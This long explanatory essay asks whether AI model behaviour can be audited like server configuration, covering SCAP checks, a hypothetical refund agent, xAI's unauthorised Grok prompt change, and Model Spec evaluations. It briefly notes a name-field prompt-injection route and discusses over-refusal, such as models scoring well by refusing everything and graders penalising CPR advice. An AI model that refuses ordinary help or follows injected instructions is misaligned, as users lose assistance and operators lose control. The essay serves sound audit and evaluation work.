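# Can the behaviour of a trained AI model be audited like a system configuration?

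## How a configuration audit works and what it assumes

A configuration audit compares the settings of a computer system with a written list of approved settings, called the baseline. A system's configuration includes its file permissions, version numbers, password rules and the services that start with the machine. Programs now do most of the comparing. Each item in the baseline has a check, a small automated test that returns pass, fail or a reason for giving no verdict.

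Companies also use AI models where a wrong action could cost money or expose personal data, and their auditors want equally clear answers about these models. A trained model has a configuration, but people mostly want to know about its behaviour, meaning what it outputs or does across the inputs it might receive. That behaviour varies with chance, the wording of the input and time. How well the auditor's method applies to models depends on what it assumes, so it helps to examine an ordinary server audit first.

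The baseline usually comes from outside the company. NIST, the US standards institute, maintains a repository of security checklists for this purpose (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026, *National Checklist Program for IT Products*). Two large families of checklists are the Center for Internet Security (CIS) benchmarks and the guides that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes for government systems. According to *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026), US federal frameworks mandate the DISA guides, and the payment-card industry's standard accepts the CIS benchmarks.

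A scanner from one vendor can run a checklist written by someone else only if both use a common format. NIST's format is the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP). Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)*, define version 1.4 as a set of twelve component specifications. The two most relevant here are XCCDF, the language for the checklist's rules and results, and OVAL, the language for the low-level tests. OSCAL, a separate NIST format, covers the paperwork around an audit. In an example from Quinn, Mell and Kent (2006), in *The Security Content Automation Program (SCAP)*, XCCDF links an authentication policy to the requirement that passwords have at least eight characters, and OVAL specifies how to look up the password-length setting on a Windows or UNIX machine.

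### One rule, from text to verdict

On a Linux server, the root account can do anything. Administrators usually log in remotely through a protocol called SSH, and DISA's guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 forbids them to log in directly as root. The entry, *RHEL 9 must not permit direct logons to the root account*, gives two reasons: personal accounts show who did what, and attackers get fewer chances to guess the root password.

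The command that accompanies the prose starts the SSH server program in debugging mode, extracts the names of the configuration files that the program loads, and searches those files for lines that begin with PermitRootLogin. The auditor looks for "PermitRootLogin no". Any other value is a finding, and so is a missing or commented-out line.

OVAL breaks such a check into parts. In the OVAL Project's terms, an object specifies what to collect from the machine, a state specifies the expected value, and a test compares the two and returns true or false. Criteria combine tests with AND, OR and NOT. For the root login rule, the object would be every active PermitRootLogin line in the loaded files, and the state would be the value "no". The test would require that at least one such line exist and that all of them match. This reproduces DISA's conditions exactly, because the test fails if the line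 is missing or if any line is set to "yes".

The scanner runs the test and translates the OVAL result into a verdict on the rule. For a compliance definition, SCAP 1.4 specifies the following translation, with the meanings taken from NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*.

| OVAL result | Verdict on the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
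| true | pass | The machine satisfies every condition of the rule |
| false | fail | It does not |
| error | error | The scanner could not finish, for example because it lacked privileges |
| unknown | unknown | The scanner met a problem, such as output it could not interpret |
| not applicable | notapplicable | The rule concerns, say, another version of the operating system |
| not evaluated | notchecked | The scanner did not evaluate the rule |

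The first two rows swap for a definition that looks for a known vulnerability, because "true" then means that the flaw is present and the rule fails. Under this table, a scanner can't report a pass when it hasn't determined whether the system meets the rule, which is a large part of why people trust the format.

People still write most checks by hand from the prose of the guide, as *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (2022) points out, and they make mistakes. ComplianceAsCode, an open-source project that produces such checks, has a training exercise in which the student discovers that the check for one rule is wrong. An auditor may also overrule the scanner, provided the record keeps the old result, the new one, the time, a reason and the name of whoever authorised the change. NIST gives the example of a failed check on a machine whose access rules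 were stricter than the benchmark's writers had planned for.

### Five assumptions

The root login check works because a server has certain convenient properties. Five of them matter for what follows.

1. The relevant state can be read. The answer sits in a file, and a program with enough privileges can open it. This takes more care than it seems to. OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, obeys the first occurrence of a keyword and reads small supplementary files before the rest of its configuration, as Tenable's *RHEL 10 must not permit direct logins to the root account* explains. Red Hat describes the resulting puzzle: an administrator sets the value to "yes" in the main file and root still cannot log in, because a hardening tool has written "no" in a supplementary one. There is also a gap between file and process. DISA's fix ends with a restart of the SSH service, and a scan between the edit and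 the restart would find "no" on disk while the running server still admits root.

2. The settings are finite in number. A CIS profile for an Ubuntu 22.04 server has 247 rules. That is tedious for a person and a matter of minutes for a scanner, and at the end the auditor has tried every rule on the list.

3. Each rule is a computable yes-or-no test. "PermitRootLogin equals no" needs no judgement. Where no program can get at the answer, SCAP falls back on OCIL, a format for questionnaires that people fill in, so even the classic audit has an edge beyond which it asks somebody.

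4. The same state gives the same verdict. The check compares stored values and involves no chance. A second scan of an unchanged machine may end in an error if it runs under a weaker account, which is one reason why SCAP results must identify the account used, but it should not turn a pass into a fail.

5. The verdict holds until a visible change. Each SCAP result carries a start and an end time, and strictly it describes only that interval. Auditors rely on it for longer because settings do not drift by themselves: somebody edits a file or installs a package, and the edit leaves a mark. Tools that compare files with a stored snapshot pick up such marks. Quinn and Heiserman count the detection of unauthorised changes among the purposes of a checklist and recommend feeding checklists into continuous monitoring.

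The fourth and fifth assumptions are the ones that people rarely write down, presumably because on a server they seldom cause trouble.

### What a pass is worth

Passing every rule does not prove that a server is secure. Quinn and Heiserman write that no checklist can make a system completely secure or remove the need for patching. Prisaca and colleagues put the security value of a checklist outside SCAP's scope, so a scanner can work perfectly even if the checklist it runs is worthless.

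Respected checklists can also be incomplete. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three US security standards and found 148 problems that would remain under perfect compliance. Expert partners assessed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own organisations and judged another 10 plausible elsewhere. The standards cover procedures as well as settings, so not all of the problems are missing configuration rules.

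In *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment*, Paul and Alsmadi (2026) hardened default Ubuntu servers in stages. Full hardening raised the number of CIS rules passed from 137 of 237 to 163 of 243. The totals presumably differ because the score ignores rules that return neither pass nor fail. Switching on the firewall helped most. It closed off all but one port, and the four vulnerabilities that a network scan had confirmed at the start no longer appeared in the results. Known flaws in the installed version of OpenSSH remained, because only an upgrade removes them.

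Then they installed a deliberately insecure web application, which teachers use to demonstrate attacks on databases and browsers, and hardened the server it ran on. The CIS score rose from 57.0 to 66.3, but the application was as easy to break into as before. The configuration checks could not have detected this because they examine the operating system, not the program running on it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner but points the same way. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies that relate security measures to real incidents. In one of them, by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that used hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next best measure. This is a correlation drawn from questionnaires, and firms that harden their systems probably do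 other things well too. According to Strategic Risk's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective*, Marsh used "hardening" to mean tools that enforce settings and redeploy them, which is more than passing a scan once. Woods and Seymour, who both had posts at a cyber insurer, conclude that how an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it can report having it.

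Hardening also has drawbacks. According to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), administrators who ask for help online report features that stop working after they apply a hardening guide.

A server audit establishes that particular settings had particular values at a particular time, and those values tend to block some known kinds of attack. It is fair to hold an audit of an AI model to a similarly modest standard, so it should not have to prove that the model is safe. It is harder to know whether a model audit can establish even a claim that narrow.

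### A language model in the same terms

A language model computes a function. Its input is a context, a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, often many billions of numbers that training has fixed, determine which function it is. To produce text, the software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole output y = (y₁, y₂, …) in context x is therefore a product:

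p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks that token.

The prompt is the text that a model receives as input. In a commercial product, it normally begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's text. Many models can also make tool calls, in which the model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a request to look up an order, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the context. A model that works through a task by choosing one such action after another is an agent. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and actions in one run. The serving stack is everything between a request and its answer,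 including weights, prompts, filters, decoding settings, software and hardware.

Much of the serving stack is configuration in the old sense. Its behaviour is another matter, and the two kinds of claim look different when written down. For a server in state s, the auditor reports

check(s) = pass.

For a model M the corresponding report has the form

Pr[ g(x, y) = violation ] ≤ e, where x is drawn from D and y from M(· | x).

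The formula means that the violation rate is at most e over inputs drawn from the distribution D. D describes which inputs count and how often each occurs. The grader g is the person, program or model that decides whether an output breaks the rule. Changing D or g can change the result even if the model stays the same.

These assumptions fail in different ways for a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can read all of them, but nobody can look up whether the model will give a customer legal advice the way one looks up PermitRootLogin. The inputs are finite but far too numerous to test, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible messages of a thousand tokens. Repeating a test is no longer redundant, because a model that breaks a rule in 2% of its answers to a prompt will pass a single trial of that prompt 98% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of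 this randomness but doesn't reduce the number of possible prompts. The audit's result can also become outdated without any change to the system, because D depends on the world outside it. After a product recall, for example, a shop's customers write angrier messages about different things, and the rate an auditor measured before the recall may no longer hold.

Even a low bound e can allow regular violations. An agent that handles 20,000 conversations a week and breaks the rule in 0.1% of them will do so about 20 times a week, which is consistent with an audit finding of "at most 0.1%".

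### The refund agent

An invented case makes this concrete. An online shop runs a customer-service agent on a language model. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, issues refunds, changes account details and can pass a case to a member of staff. The shop has set four rules:

- R1: The live system prompt equals the approved one.
- R2: The agent issues no refund above $500 without recorded human approval.
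- R3: The agent verifies a customer's identity before any account change.
- R4: The agent gives no legal advice.

R1 could go into a server checklist unchanged, because the approved prompt and the live prompt are both text, and a program can compare them character by character. All five assumptions hold as long as the auditor reads the prompt that the running system uses. Reading a copy in some other file would repeat the OpenSSH problem.

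R2 concerns actions, so a program can check a complete trace by finding each refund above $500 and looking for the approval. The check gives a yes-or-no answer once the shop has settled details such as how to treat two $300 refunds on one order. A clean trace shows only that the agent made no forbidden refunds in the period it covers. Whether the agent will make one tomorrow depends on how it behaves, unless the shop routes every refund through a component that can refuse it, which security engineers call a reference monitor.

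R3 also depends on the order of actions, so an auditor can't check it by looking at any single action. Even if the trace contains both a verification and an account change, the agent may have broken the rule by making the change first or by verifying a different customer.

R4 has no exact test. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop must take back a broken kettle. An agent that quotes the shop's thirty-day policy has given no legal advice, and one that tells the customer to sue and predicts a win plainly has. But if an agent says that consumer law may give the customer rights beyond the policy, two competent lawyers could disagree about whether that is legal advice.

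## Checking the parts of an AI system that really are configuration

Only R1 of the shop's four rules is purely about a setting, but the refund agent has many other settings. An auditor can compare these with their approved values before running any test conversations. This takes little effort, and a later finding about behaviour is hard to use if nobody knows which model and prompt produced that behaviour.

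### An inventory for the refund agent

An auditor can download a checklist for a server from CIS or DISA, but will probably have to write one for the agent, starting with a list of everything a program can read and compare.

| Component | Check | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The hash of each weight file equals the approved hash | A shop that rents its model sees only the model's name |
| System prompt | The hash of the text that reaches the model equals the approved hash | The file in the code repository may differ from the live text |
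| Decoding settings | Temperature, output limit and so on equal the approved values | If a request omits a value, a default applies, and an upgrade can change the default |
| Tool permissions | The agent can call only the approved tools, within the approved limits | The limit may sit in the payment system, outside the agent's own settings |
| Filters | The version and rule file of each filter match the approved ones | An installed filter may be switched off |
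| Other software | Every package and version is on the approved list | The list may describe the machine that built the software, not the one that runs it |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and in practice two different files never share a hash. An auditor can therefore check hundreds of gigabytes of weights by comparing two short strings. The last row of the table relies on a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in a system.

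If the shop rents its model, the auditor can't hash the weights, and the provider could replace the model without changing its name. The auditor should therefore mark the first row "notchecked" unless the provider offers hardware attestation (a signed statement from the machine about what it has loaded).

R2 has a counterpart in the inventory too. If the payment system limits refunds made without approval, a program can check that the limit is $500. That check does not cover what the agent will try to do.

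### R1 as a hash comparison

To check R1, a program hashes the system prompt when the shop approves it and stores the hash with the date and the approver's name. Later, a second program captures the system prompt as the serving stack passes it to the model, hashes it, and compares the two hashes. The check passes if the hashes match and fails if they differ. If the second program can't capture the live text, the result is an error.

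The shop could also compare the full texts, which would show what had changed. But a hash is short enough to fit in every line of a log, and an outside auditor can check it without seeing a confidential prompt.

The comparison is so strict that an extra space at the end of the prompt makes it fail, even if no customer would notice the difference. Many system prompts also contain parts that change, such as today's date or the customer's name, so the hash of the finished text would be different in every conversation. The shop can instead hash the fixed template and check the inserted fields separately. The name field needs its own rule, because otherwise a customer could add an instruction to the system prompt by registering it as a name.

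An incident with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why such a check is useful. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. For several hours, users noticed the bot bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI called the change unauthorised, the same explanation it had given for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that whoever made the May change bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes, and that the company did not name the person.

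A check like R1, run every minute on the live prompt, would have failed by about 3:16. Bypassing the review would not have prevented this, because the check looks at the text in use, however it got there. Someone with write access to the approved hash could have made the check pass by changing the hash, so the people who can edit the prompt must not be able to edit the baseline.

xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and it began to publish Grok's prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication lets outsiders criticise the official text. It doesn't let them confirm that the live bot uses it, which is the OpenSSH problem again.

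Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and The Decoder notes that xAI did not clarify whether the same prompt change was responsible. If xAI had logged a hash of the prompt with each answer, it could at least have established which prompt was in use. But comparing hashes would only have shown that the prompt had changed, and no one could have predicted the answers about South Africa from that. R1 would still have passed if a reviewer had approved the same text.

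### Putting the checks into the release process

An auditor who runs these checks once a year will miss a change that lasts a few hours. Many companies release models through an automated pipeline and can build the checks into it. This approach is called policy-as-code. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as machine-readable policies that people can version, test and enforce by computer.

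Open Policy Agent, a widely used tool, takes structured data describing a situation, evaluates it against rules written in a language called Rego and returns a decision. For the refund agent, the input would be the inventory with its current hashes and versions, and the rule would allow a release only if every value matched the baseline. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a classic Rego policy for access to data combines facts about the user, the device and the data, but has no field for the action. That is enough for an inventory, which consists of such facts, but not for R2.

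*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of mechanisms like these. In a design by Butt and colleagues, the release gate "fails closed", meaning that a model moves to the next stage only if all the required evidence exists and satisfies the policy. SCAP follows the same principle. Another design in the review hashes the training data, scripts, settings and weights together, so a change to any of them changes one master hash. An auditor can then tell whether anybody has altered the record, though the hash can't prove that the weights came from that data.

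Much of this work consists of architectures and prototypes, and fewer studies test them in realistic production settings. Nirujan and colleagues cite Zampetti and colleagues, who analysed 53,925 open-source projects and found that developers adopt simple tools for logging experiments much more readily than tools for checking models after release.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that passes a company's requests to models from several vendors. Adding a model means changing validated database records, and every step is logged. Policies can refer to labels, such as a class of model, so existing restrictions apply to a newly labelled model without being edited. New controls first run in a "shadow mode" that records what they would have blocked. An auditor can therefore look up which models the company serves and under which restrictions.

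### OSCAL and the credit-scoring model

The most direct attempt to apply the security auditor's format to AI uses OSCAL, NIST's machine-readable format for audit documents. It covers catalogues of controls, selections from those catalogues, descriptions of how a system meets the controls, assessment plans, assessment results and lists of repairs. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires OSCAL. However, *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) points out that OSCAL assessment plans mostly describe tasks for people rather than tests for a machine.

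In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues added 16 properties to OSCAL to close this gap. Three make a control executable by specifying a metric, a comparison operator and a threshold. Another records the writer's justification for the threshold. Others record when the control applies, which risk it addresses and whether a failure should produce a log entry, a warning or a halt. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that makes the accompanying software, Venturalítica.

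While a training script runs, the software also records hashes of the data and the finished weights, a bill of materials, and details of the machine. In a second test, on a downloaded model that segments medical scans, it recorded the weights' hashes, 47 software dependencies and the type of graphics processor. Recording these details is ordinary configuration auditing, and it should also work for a language model, although Cilla Ugarte and colleagues leave language models to future work.

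For the main test, the team trained a simple credit-scoring model on 1,000 historical German loans and applied five controls, three to the data and two to the model.

| Applied to | Control | Measured | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Class imbalance | 0.429 | above 0.20 | pass |
| Data | Gender disparate impact | 0.818 | above 0.80 | pass |
| Data | Age disparate impact | 0.286 | above 0.50 | fail |
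| Model | Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | pass |
| Model | Gender gap in predictions | 0.012 | below 0.10 | pass |

The data controls in this scanner-like report don't quite measure what their descriptions say they do. According to Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a tutorial with the same data and values, the first control requires the smaller class to make up at least 20% of the dataset. The data contain 700 good credits and 300 bad ones, so the smaller class makes up 30%. The reported value, 0.429, is instead the ratio of bad credits to good ones (300/700). A dataset with only 17% bad credits would pass this control even though it breaks the rule as written.

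The gender control is more troubling because the paper reports two conflicting results for it. The control measures disparate impact, which is the rate of some outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. The threshold of 0.80 comes from a US guideline on employment discrimination. The table in the paper gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes. The text gives a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not explain the difference.

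Both rates are close to the 30% of credits that went bad, so "positive" evidently means a bad credit here. If the engineer counts good credits instead, the rates are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, and their ratio of 0.897 passes comfortably. The result therefore depends on which outcome the engineer counts, which the threshold doesn't specify.

The result also depends on the column used for gender, which in the tutorial is "Personal status and sex" from Hofmann's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). That may explain the two ratios, if the software compared groups that mix sex with marital status while the text compares women with men. Neither comparison is reliable, because the original coding contains "severe errors", according to a corrected edition of the data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). It states that this field cannot show a person's sex,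 because single men share a code with women who are not single.

Venturalitica's *Level 1*, another tutorial, has a compliance officer set the threshold and an engineer decide which column means "gender". An auditor who reads only the officer's part sees a clear rule and a pass, but not the engineer's choice of column. The tutorial describes the failed age control as a ratio "for raw age". If the software treats each year of age as a separate group, the 1,000 borrowers are split into many small groups, and a few unlucky loans in one of them could produce a ratio as low as 0.286.

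### Why "accuracy at least 0.70" is not a setting

Like the rule that a password must have at least eight characters, the accuracy control consists of a name, an operator and a number. But while the minimum password length is stored on the machine, accuracy isn't stored anywhere in the model. Somebody has to choose cases, run the model on them and count the correct answers. The result is an estimate of how the model would do on other cases of the same kind.

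The tutorial holds back a fifth of the loans for this purpose, which makes 200 cases. If Cilla Ugarte and colleagues did the same, an accuracy of 0.795 means 159 correct answers. The standard error is

√(0.795 × 0.205 / 200) ≈ 0.029,

so the plausible range for the true accuracy runs from about 0.74 to 0.85. This model clears the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 0.68 should fail, but on 200 random cases it would score 0.70 or better about three times in ten.

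The tutorial's code hides this uncertainty by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which loans go into the test set. Every run on the same software should therefore give the same accuracy, so the control appears to meet the fourth assumption of a configuration audit, that the same state gives the same verdict. But a different seed would pick different loans and could change the verdict on a borderline model.

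The estimate also holds only for loans like those in the dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates them to 1973–1975 and notes that bad credits are heavily overrepresented, so a bank's present applicants would look quite different. Since 70% of the credits in the data are good, a program that approved everybody would be right about 70% of the time, which is roughly the threshold.

The control is still useful, but it belongs with claims of the form Pr[violation] ≤ e, for which the report has to include the cases tested, their number and the uncertainty. A record with fields only for the threshold and the result has nowhere to put the uncertainty.

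### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is developing lists of controls for AI systems that could save auditors some of the work of writing their own. Each list is an overlay, which adapts NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of computer system. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) after an executive order required federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

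NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases: generative models such as chatbots, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The most detailed text so far, an annotated outline from January (NIST, 2026), covers predictive models, such as programs that screen job applications. It extends the existing control on baseline configurations to machine-learning libraries, model architectures, data pipelines and the model's own configuration files. It also proposes vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at regular intervals. It lists integrity checks on software, the control closest to hashing the weights, as a possible addition.

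NIST planned to publish a draft of this overlay for comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the whole series in 2027. Its project page, updated in October, still lists no public draft. The volume on agents, which the shop would need, comes last in the planned order.

The overlays cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They could support R1, and access controls would help with R2. R4 is outside their scope, because an agent can give a customer bad legal advice without any security breach.

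In its outline, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, and asks organisations to include behaviour when they analyse the impact of a change. An administrator who changes PermitRootLogin from "no" to "yes" on a server knows what will happen, but an operator who rewrites one sentence of a system prompt may change answers on subjects that the sentence doesn't mention.

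### What a full set of passes establishes

If every check in the shop's inventory passes, the auditor knows that the approved weights are running with the approved prompt, settings, tools and filters. The auditor still has to run the agent to learn how it behaves, unless somebody can prove a property of the weights themselves.

The approved agent may already break the rules. If it gave legal advice in 2% of conversations when the shop approved it, it can keep doing so while every hash still matches. A failed check doesn't show how behaviour has changed either, because correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes the hash, as does adding an instruction to ignore the refund limit.

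Passing these checks becomes more useful once somebody has tested the agent. If a tester sampled 1,000 conversations last month and recorded hashes of the weights, prompt and settings, matching hashes today show that none of these has changed. The shop can then rely on last month's violation rate to the extent that customers still write the same kinds of messages.

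## Turning a rule about behaviour into a test

Before the shop can rely on last month's violation rate, somebody has to measure it. For R4, "the agent gives no legal advice", this means turning the rule into test inputs and a way of judging the outputs. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale, because several of them publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI built for it, which cover every step from a clause to a verdict.

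### From clause to verdict

The tester first splits the document into clauses that can be tested separately. Guo and Wolfe picked out 225 such clauses, which they call focus areas. One requires the assistant to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher-authority instruction. Even a rule as short as R4 contains at least two clauses: the agent must not tell customers how the law applies to their case, and it must not recommend a legal step such as suing.

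Some clauses can't be turned into tests because no answer could break them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions the company's promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. An auditor would have to read the system messages to check that, as with R1. Such clauses are the majority in codes of professional ethics. For *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) built tests from Russian professional codes, and one of their readers went through 745 clauses by hand. Only 155 of them, about one in five, could be violated by a text alone. The rest depend on what the professional does.

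Guo and Wolfe then wrote 596 short conversations to use as prompts, with the help of models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each for realism and relevance. In one of them, a developer has set up "HaikuBot", which must always answer with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three romantic haiku to choose from. The developer's instruction has higher authority than the user's, so the bot should write only one haiku.

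A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test set made up only of tempting requests. Anichkov and colleagues therefore paired each of their 3,433 conflicting requests with one that has the same setting and people but asks for something legitimate. For R4, the pair might be "Would I win if I sued you over this kettle?" and "How do I send this kettle back?" An agent that refers both customers to a lawyer breaks no rule, but it is useless to the shop because it can't handle an ordinary return.

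The rubric defines compliance for one particular prompt. For HaikuBot, a single haiku complies and any other response does not, even if it contains good poems. In theory the Model Spec should be enough for the grader, but Guo and Wolfe found that adding rubrics made the grading more accurate. A rubric for the kettle could read: "Explaining the shop's policy complies, and so does a general remark that consumer law may give further rights. Predicting the outcome of a case or recommending legal action does not." Allowing the remark about consumer law settles a question that R4 left open, so the shop's lawyer should make that decision, not the tester.

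The tester then runs the model and grades its responses. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the documentation for the code, the published results use 20 responses to each prompt. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and returns a score from 1 to 7 with a reason. It grades each response five times, and the median is the final score.

The last step is to apply a threshold to the score. Guo and Wolfe count 6 and 7 as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant. A response graded 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 has a median of 6 and passes, while one graded 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 has a median of 5 and fails. A tester who accepted a 5 could report a higher compliance rate for the same responses. Taking the median removes some of the chance variation between gradings, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes all five times.

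This takes a lot of computing. OpenAI documents a small trial run with one response and one grading for each of 587 prompts. The tested model used about 259,000 tokens and the grader about 33 million, presumably because the grader reads the Model Spec again for each grading. The published settings require 100 gradings per prompt, or nearly 60,000 for each model tested. People could not do this for every new version, so models do most of the grading.

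### What a score of 89% means

GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models that Guo and Wolfe tested, complied in 72% of cases. OpenAI o3 reached 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, the highest score. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 84% and 87%.

GPT-5 Thinking's 11% violation rate doesn't show how often it breaks the Model Spec in conversations with users, because the distribution D in the formula Pr[violation] ≤ e is here a list of 596 equally weighted prompts. A long-winded answer can count as much as a dangerous one, and a situation that users meet daily counts as much as one they meet once a year. Guo and Wolfe warn that the absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously" for this reason, and recommend comparing models within each section of the document.

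They list other limits too. The prompts are few for such a broad document, and they are simple everyday requests that don't try to trick the model. The prompts also leave out agentic settings, which matter most to the shop because its agent issues refunds. Comparisons between models need some care because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote parts of the current text, and the test skips some prompts for models that can't accept developer messages. The grader is also one of the six models tested, and it ranked first.

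A server baseline lists requirements that the machine should already meet, but OpenAI writes the Model Spec partly as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. When a model fails a clause, the failure may therefore be a defect, or the clause may describe a change that OpenAI has not yet trained into the model.

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, after the March tests. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values. The new version drops most of the style rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, while the March tests score style as one of five sections. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates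 Its Model Spec*. The same response could now get a different verdict. Because the March percentages measure agreement with the old version, an auditor who quotes them should give the version of the Model Spec, as one would for a CIS benchmark.

### An outside audit and the CPR case

Guo and Wolfe work for the company whose models they test. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier audit from Stanford University. It proposed a minimum standard called three-way consistency, under which a model should satisfy its developer's document when the developer's own model does the grading.

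The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and 23 rules Google's DeepMind had written for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot. They ran 16 models from six developers on 20 prompts for each statement or rule, 2,360 prompts in total. The consistency score was 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google.

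These three numbers don't make a fair ranking, because each company's models were given a different test, and Google's were given one written for another system. The rates also depend on how the prompts were chosen. A model generated candidates, and the team chose 20 per statement, spread evenly over the grader's scores, to draw out both good and bad responses. The choice of grader doesn't seem to explain the results, though. When Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three graders from three companies, the scores were close to those from each developer's own grader.

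How well the grading worked depended on the clause. One clause limits refusals to a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't help, with no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found this clause easy to evaluate. GPT-4.1 did well on it, while Claude models did badly because many of their refusals were long and could sound judgemental.

Under the statement about imminent harm, the assistant should try to prevent real-world harm in a dangerous situation, but it should also acknowledge its lack of expertise, suggest precautions and give only generic, non-prescriptive advice. Nearly all models scored badly. When the team read the graders' explanations, they found that the models were marked down for how they helped people in danger, not for neglecting them. In one example, every selected model explained how to perform CPR, the emergency procedure for somebody whose heart has stopped,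 and the graders marked all of them as non-compliant because the instructions were too specific.

Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the statement and graders that applied it literally rather than as intended. The wording seems the more serious problem for an auditor. The statement contains two requirements that are usually compatible but conflict in an emergency, and it doesn't specify which takes priority. Most people would use common sense to decide. A grader instructed to apply the text may not, and the result looks like any other failed check. If a developer used these verdicts as a training signal, the model would learn to withhold CPR instructions.

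### How far rubrics and human labels help

A rubric for the CPR prompt could have prevented this, and Guo and Wolfe have a procedure that would probably have caught it. For each prompt, they write hypothetical responses, which people label as compliant or not. The grader then judges the same responses with the rubric. If its verdict differs from the human label, someone checks whether the rubric, the grader's interpretation or the label was wrong. A person would presumably have labelled the CPR instructions as compliant, and the disagreement with the grader would have come up before anyone published a score.

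Better clauses also help. OpenAI observes that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". It considers a rule usable if one reader can write a response that another recognises as clearly following or breaking it. The Model Spec includes pairs of good and bad responses to hard prompts for this purpose. Such examples are useful only for cases where people could disagree, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the ones added in October have obvious answers. According to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), there is little outside advice on how to do this better.

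Rubrics and labels reduce the problem but don't remove it, partly because people disagree too. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) had one model test whether another followed 65 custom instructions that users had posted on Reddit. Two expert annotators then reviewed the conversations that the testing model had flagged as violations. They agreed that 22.2% were violations, and at least one of them judged 48.1% to be. So between 52% and 78% of the flags were false alarms, depending on whether one annotator's confirmation is enough or both are needed. Some false alarms came from unfair tests. One user wanted Australian spelling, and the testing model asked the other model to reproduce American spellings word for word, then flagged it for doing so.

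For R4, the shop could ask two lawyers to label the same answers independently. Their disagreements would show where the rubric needs another sentence.

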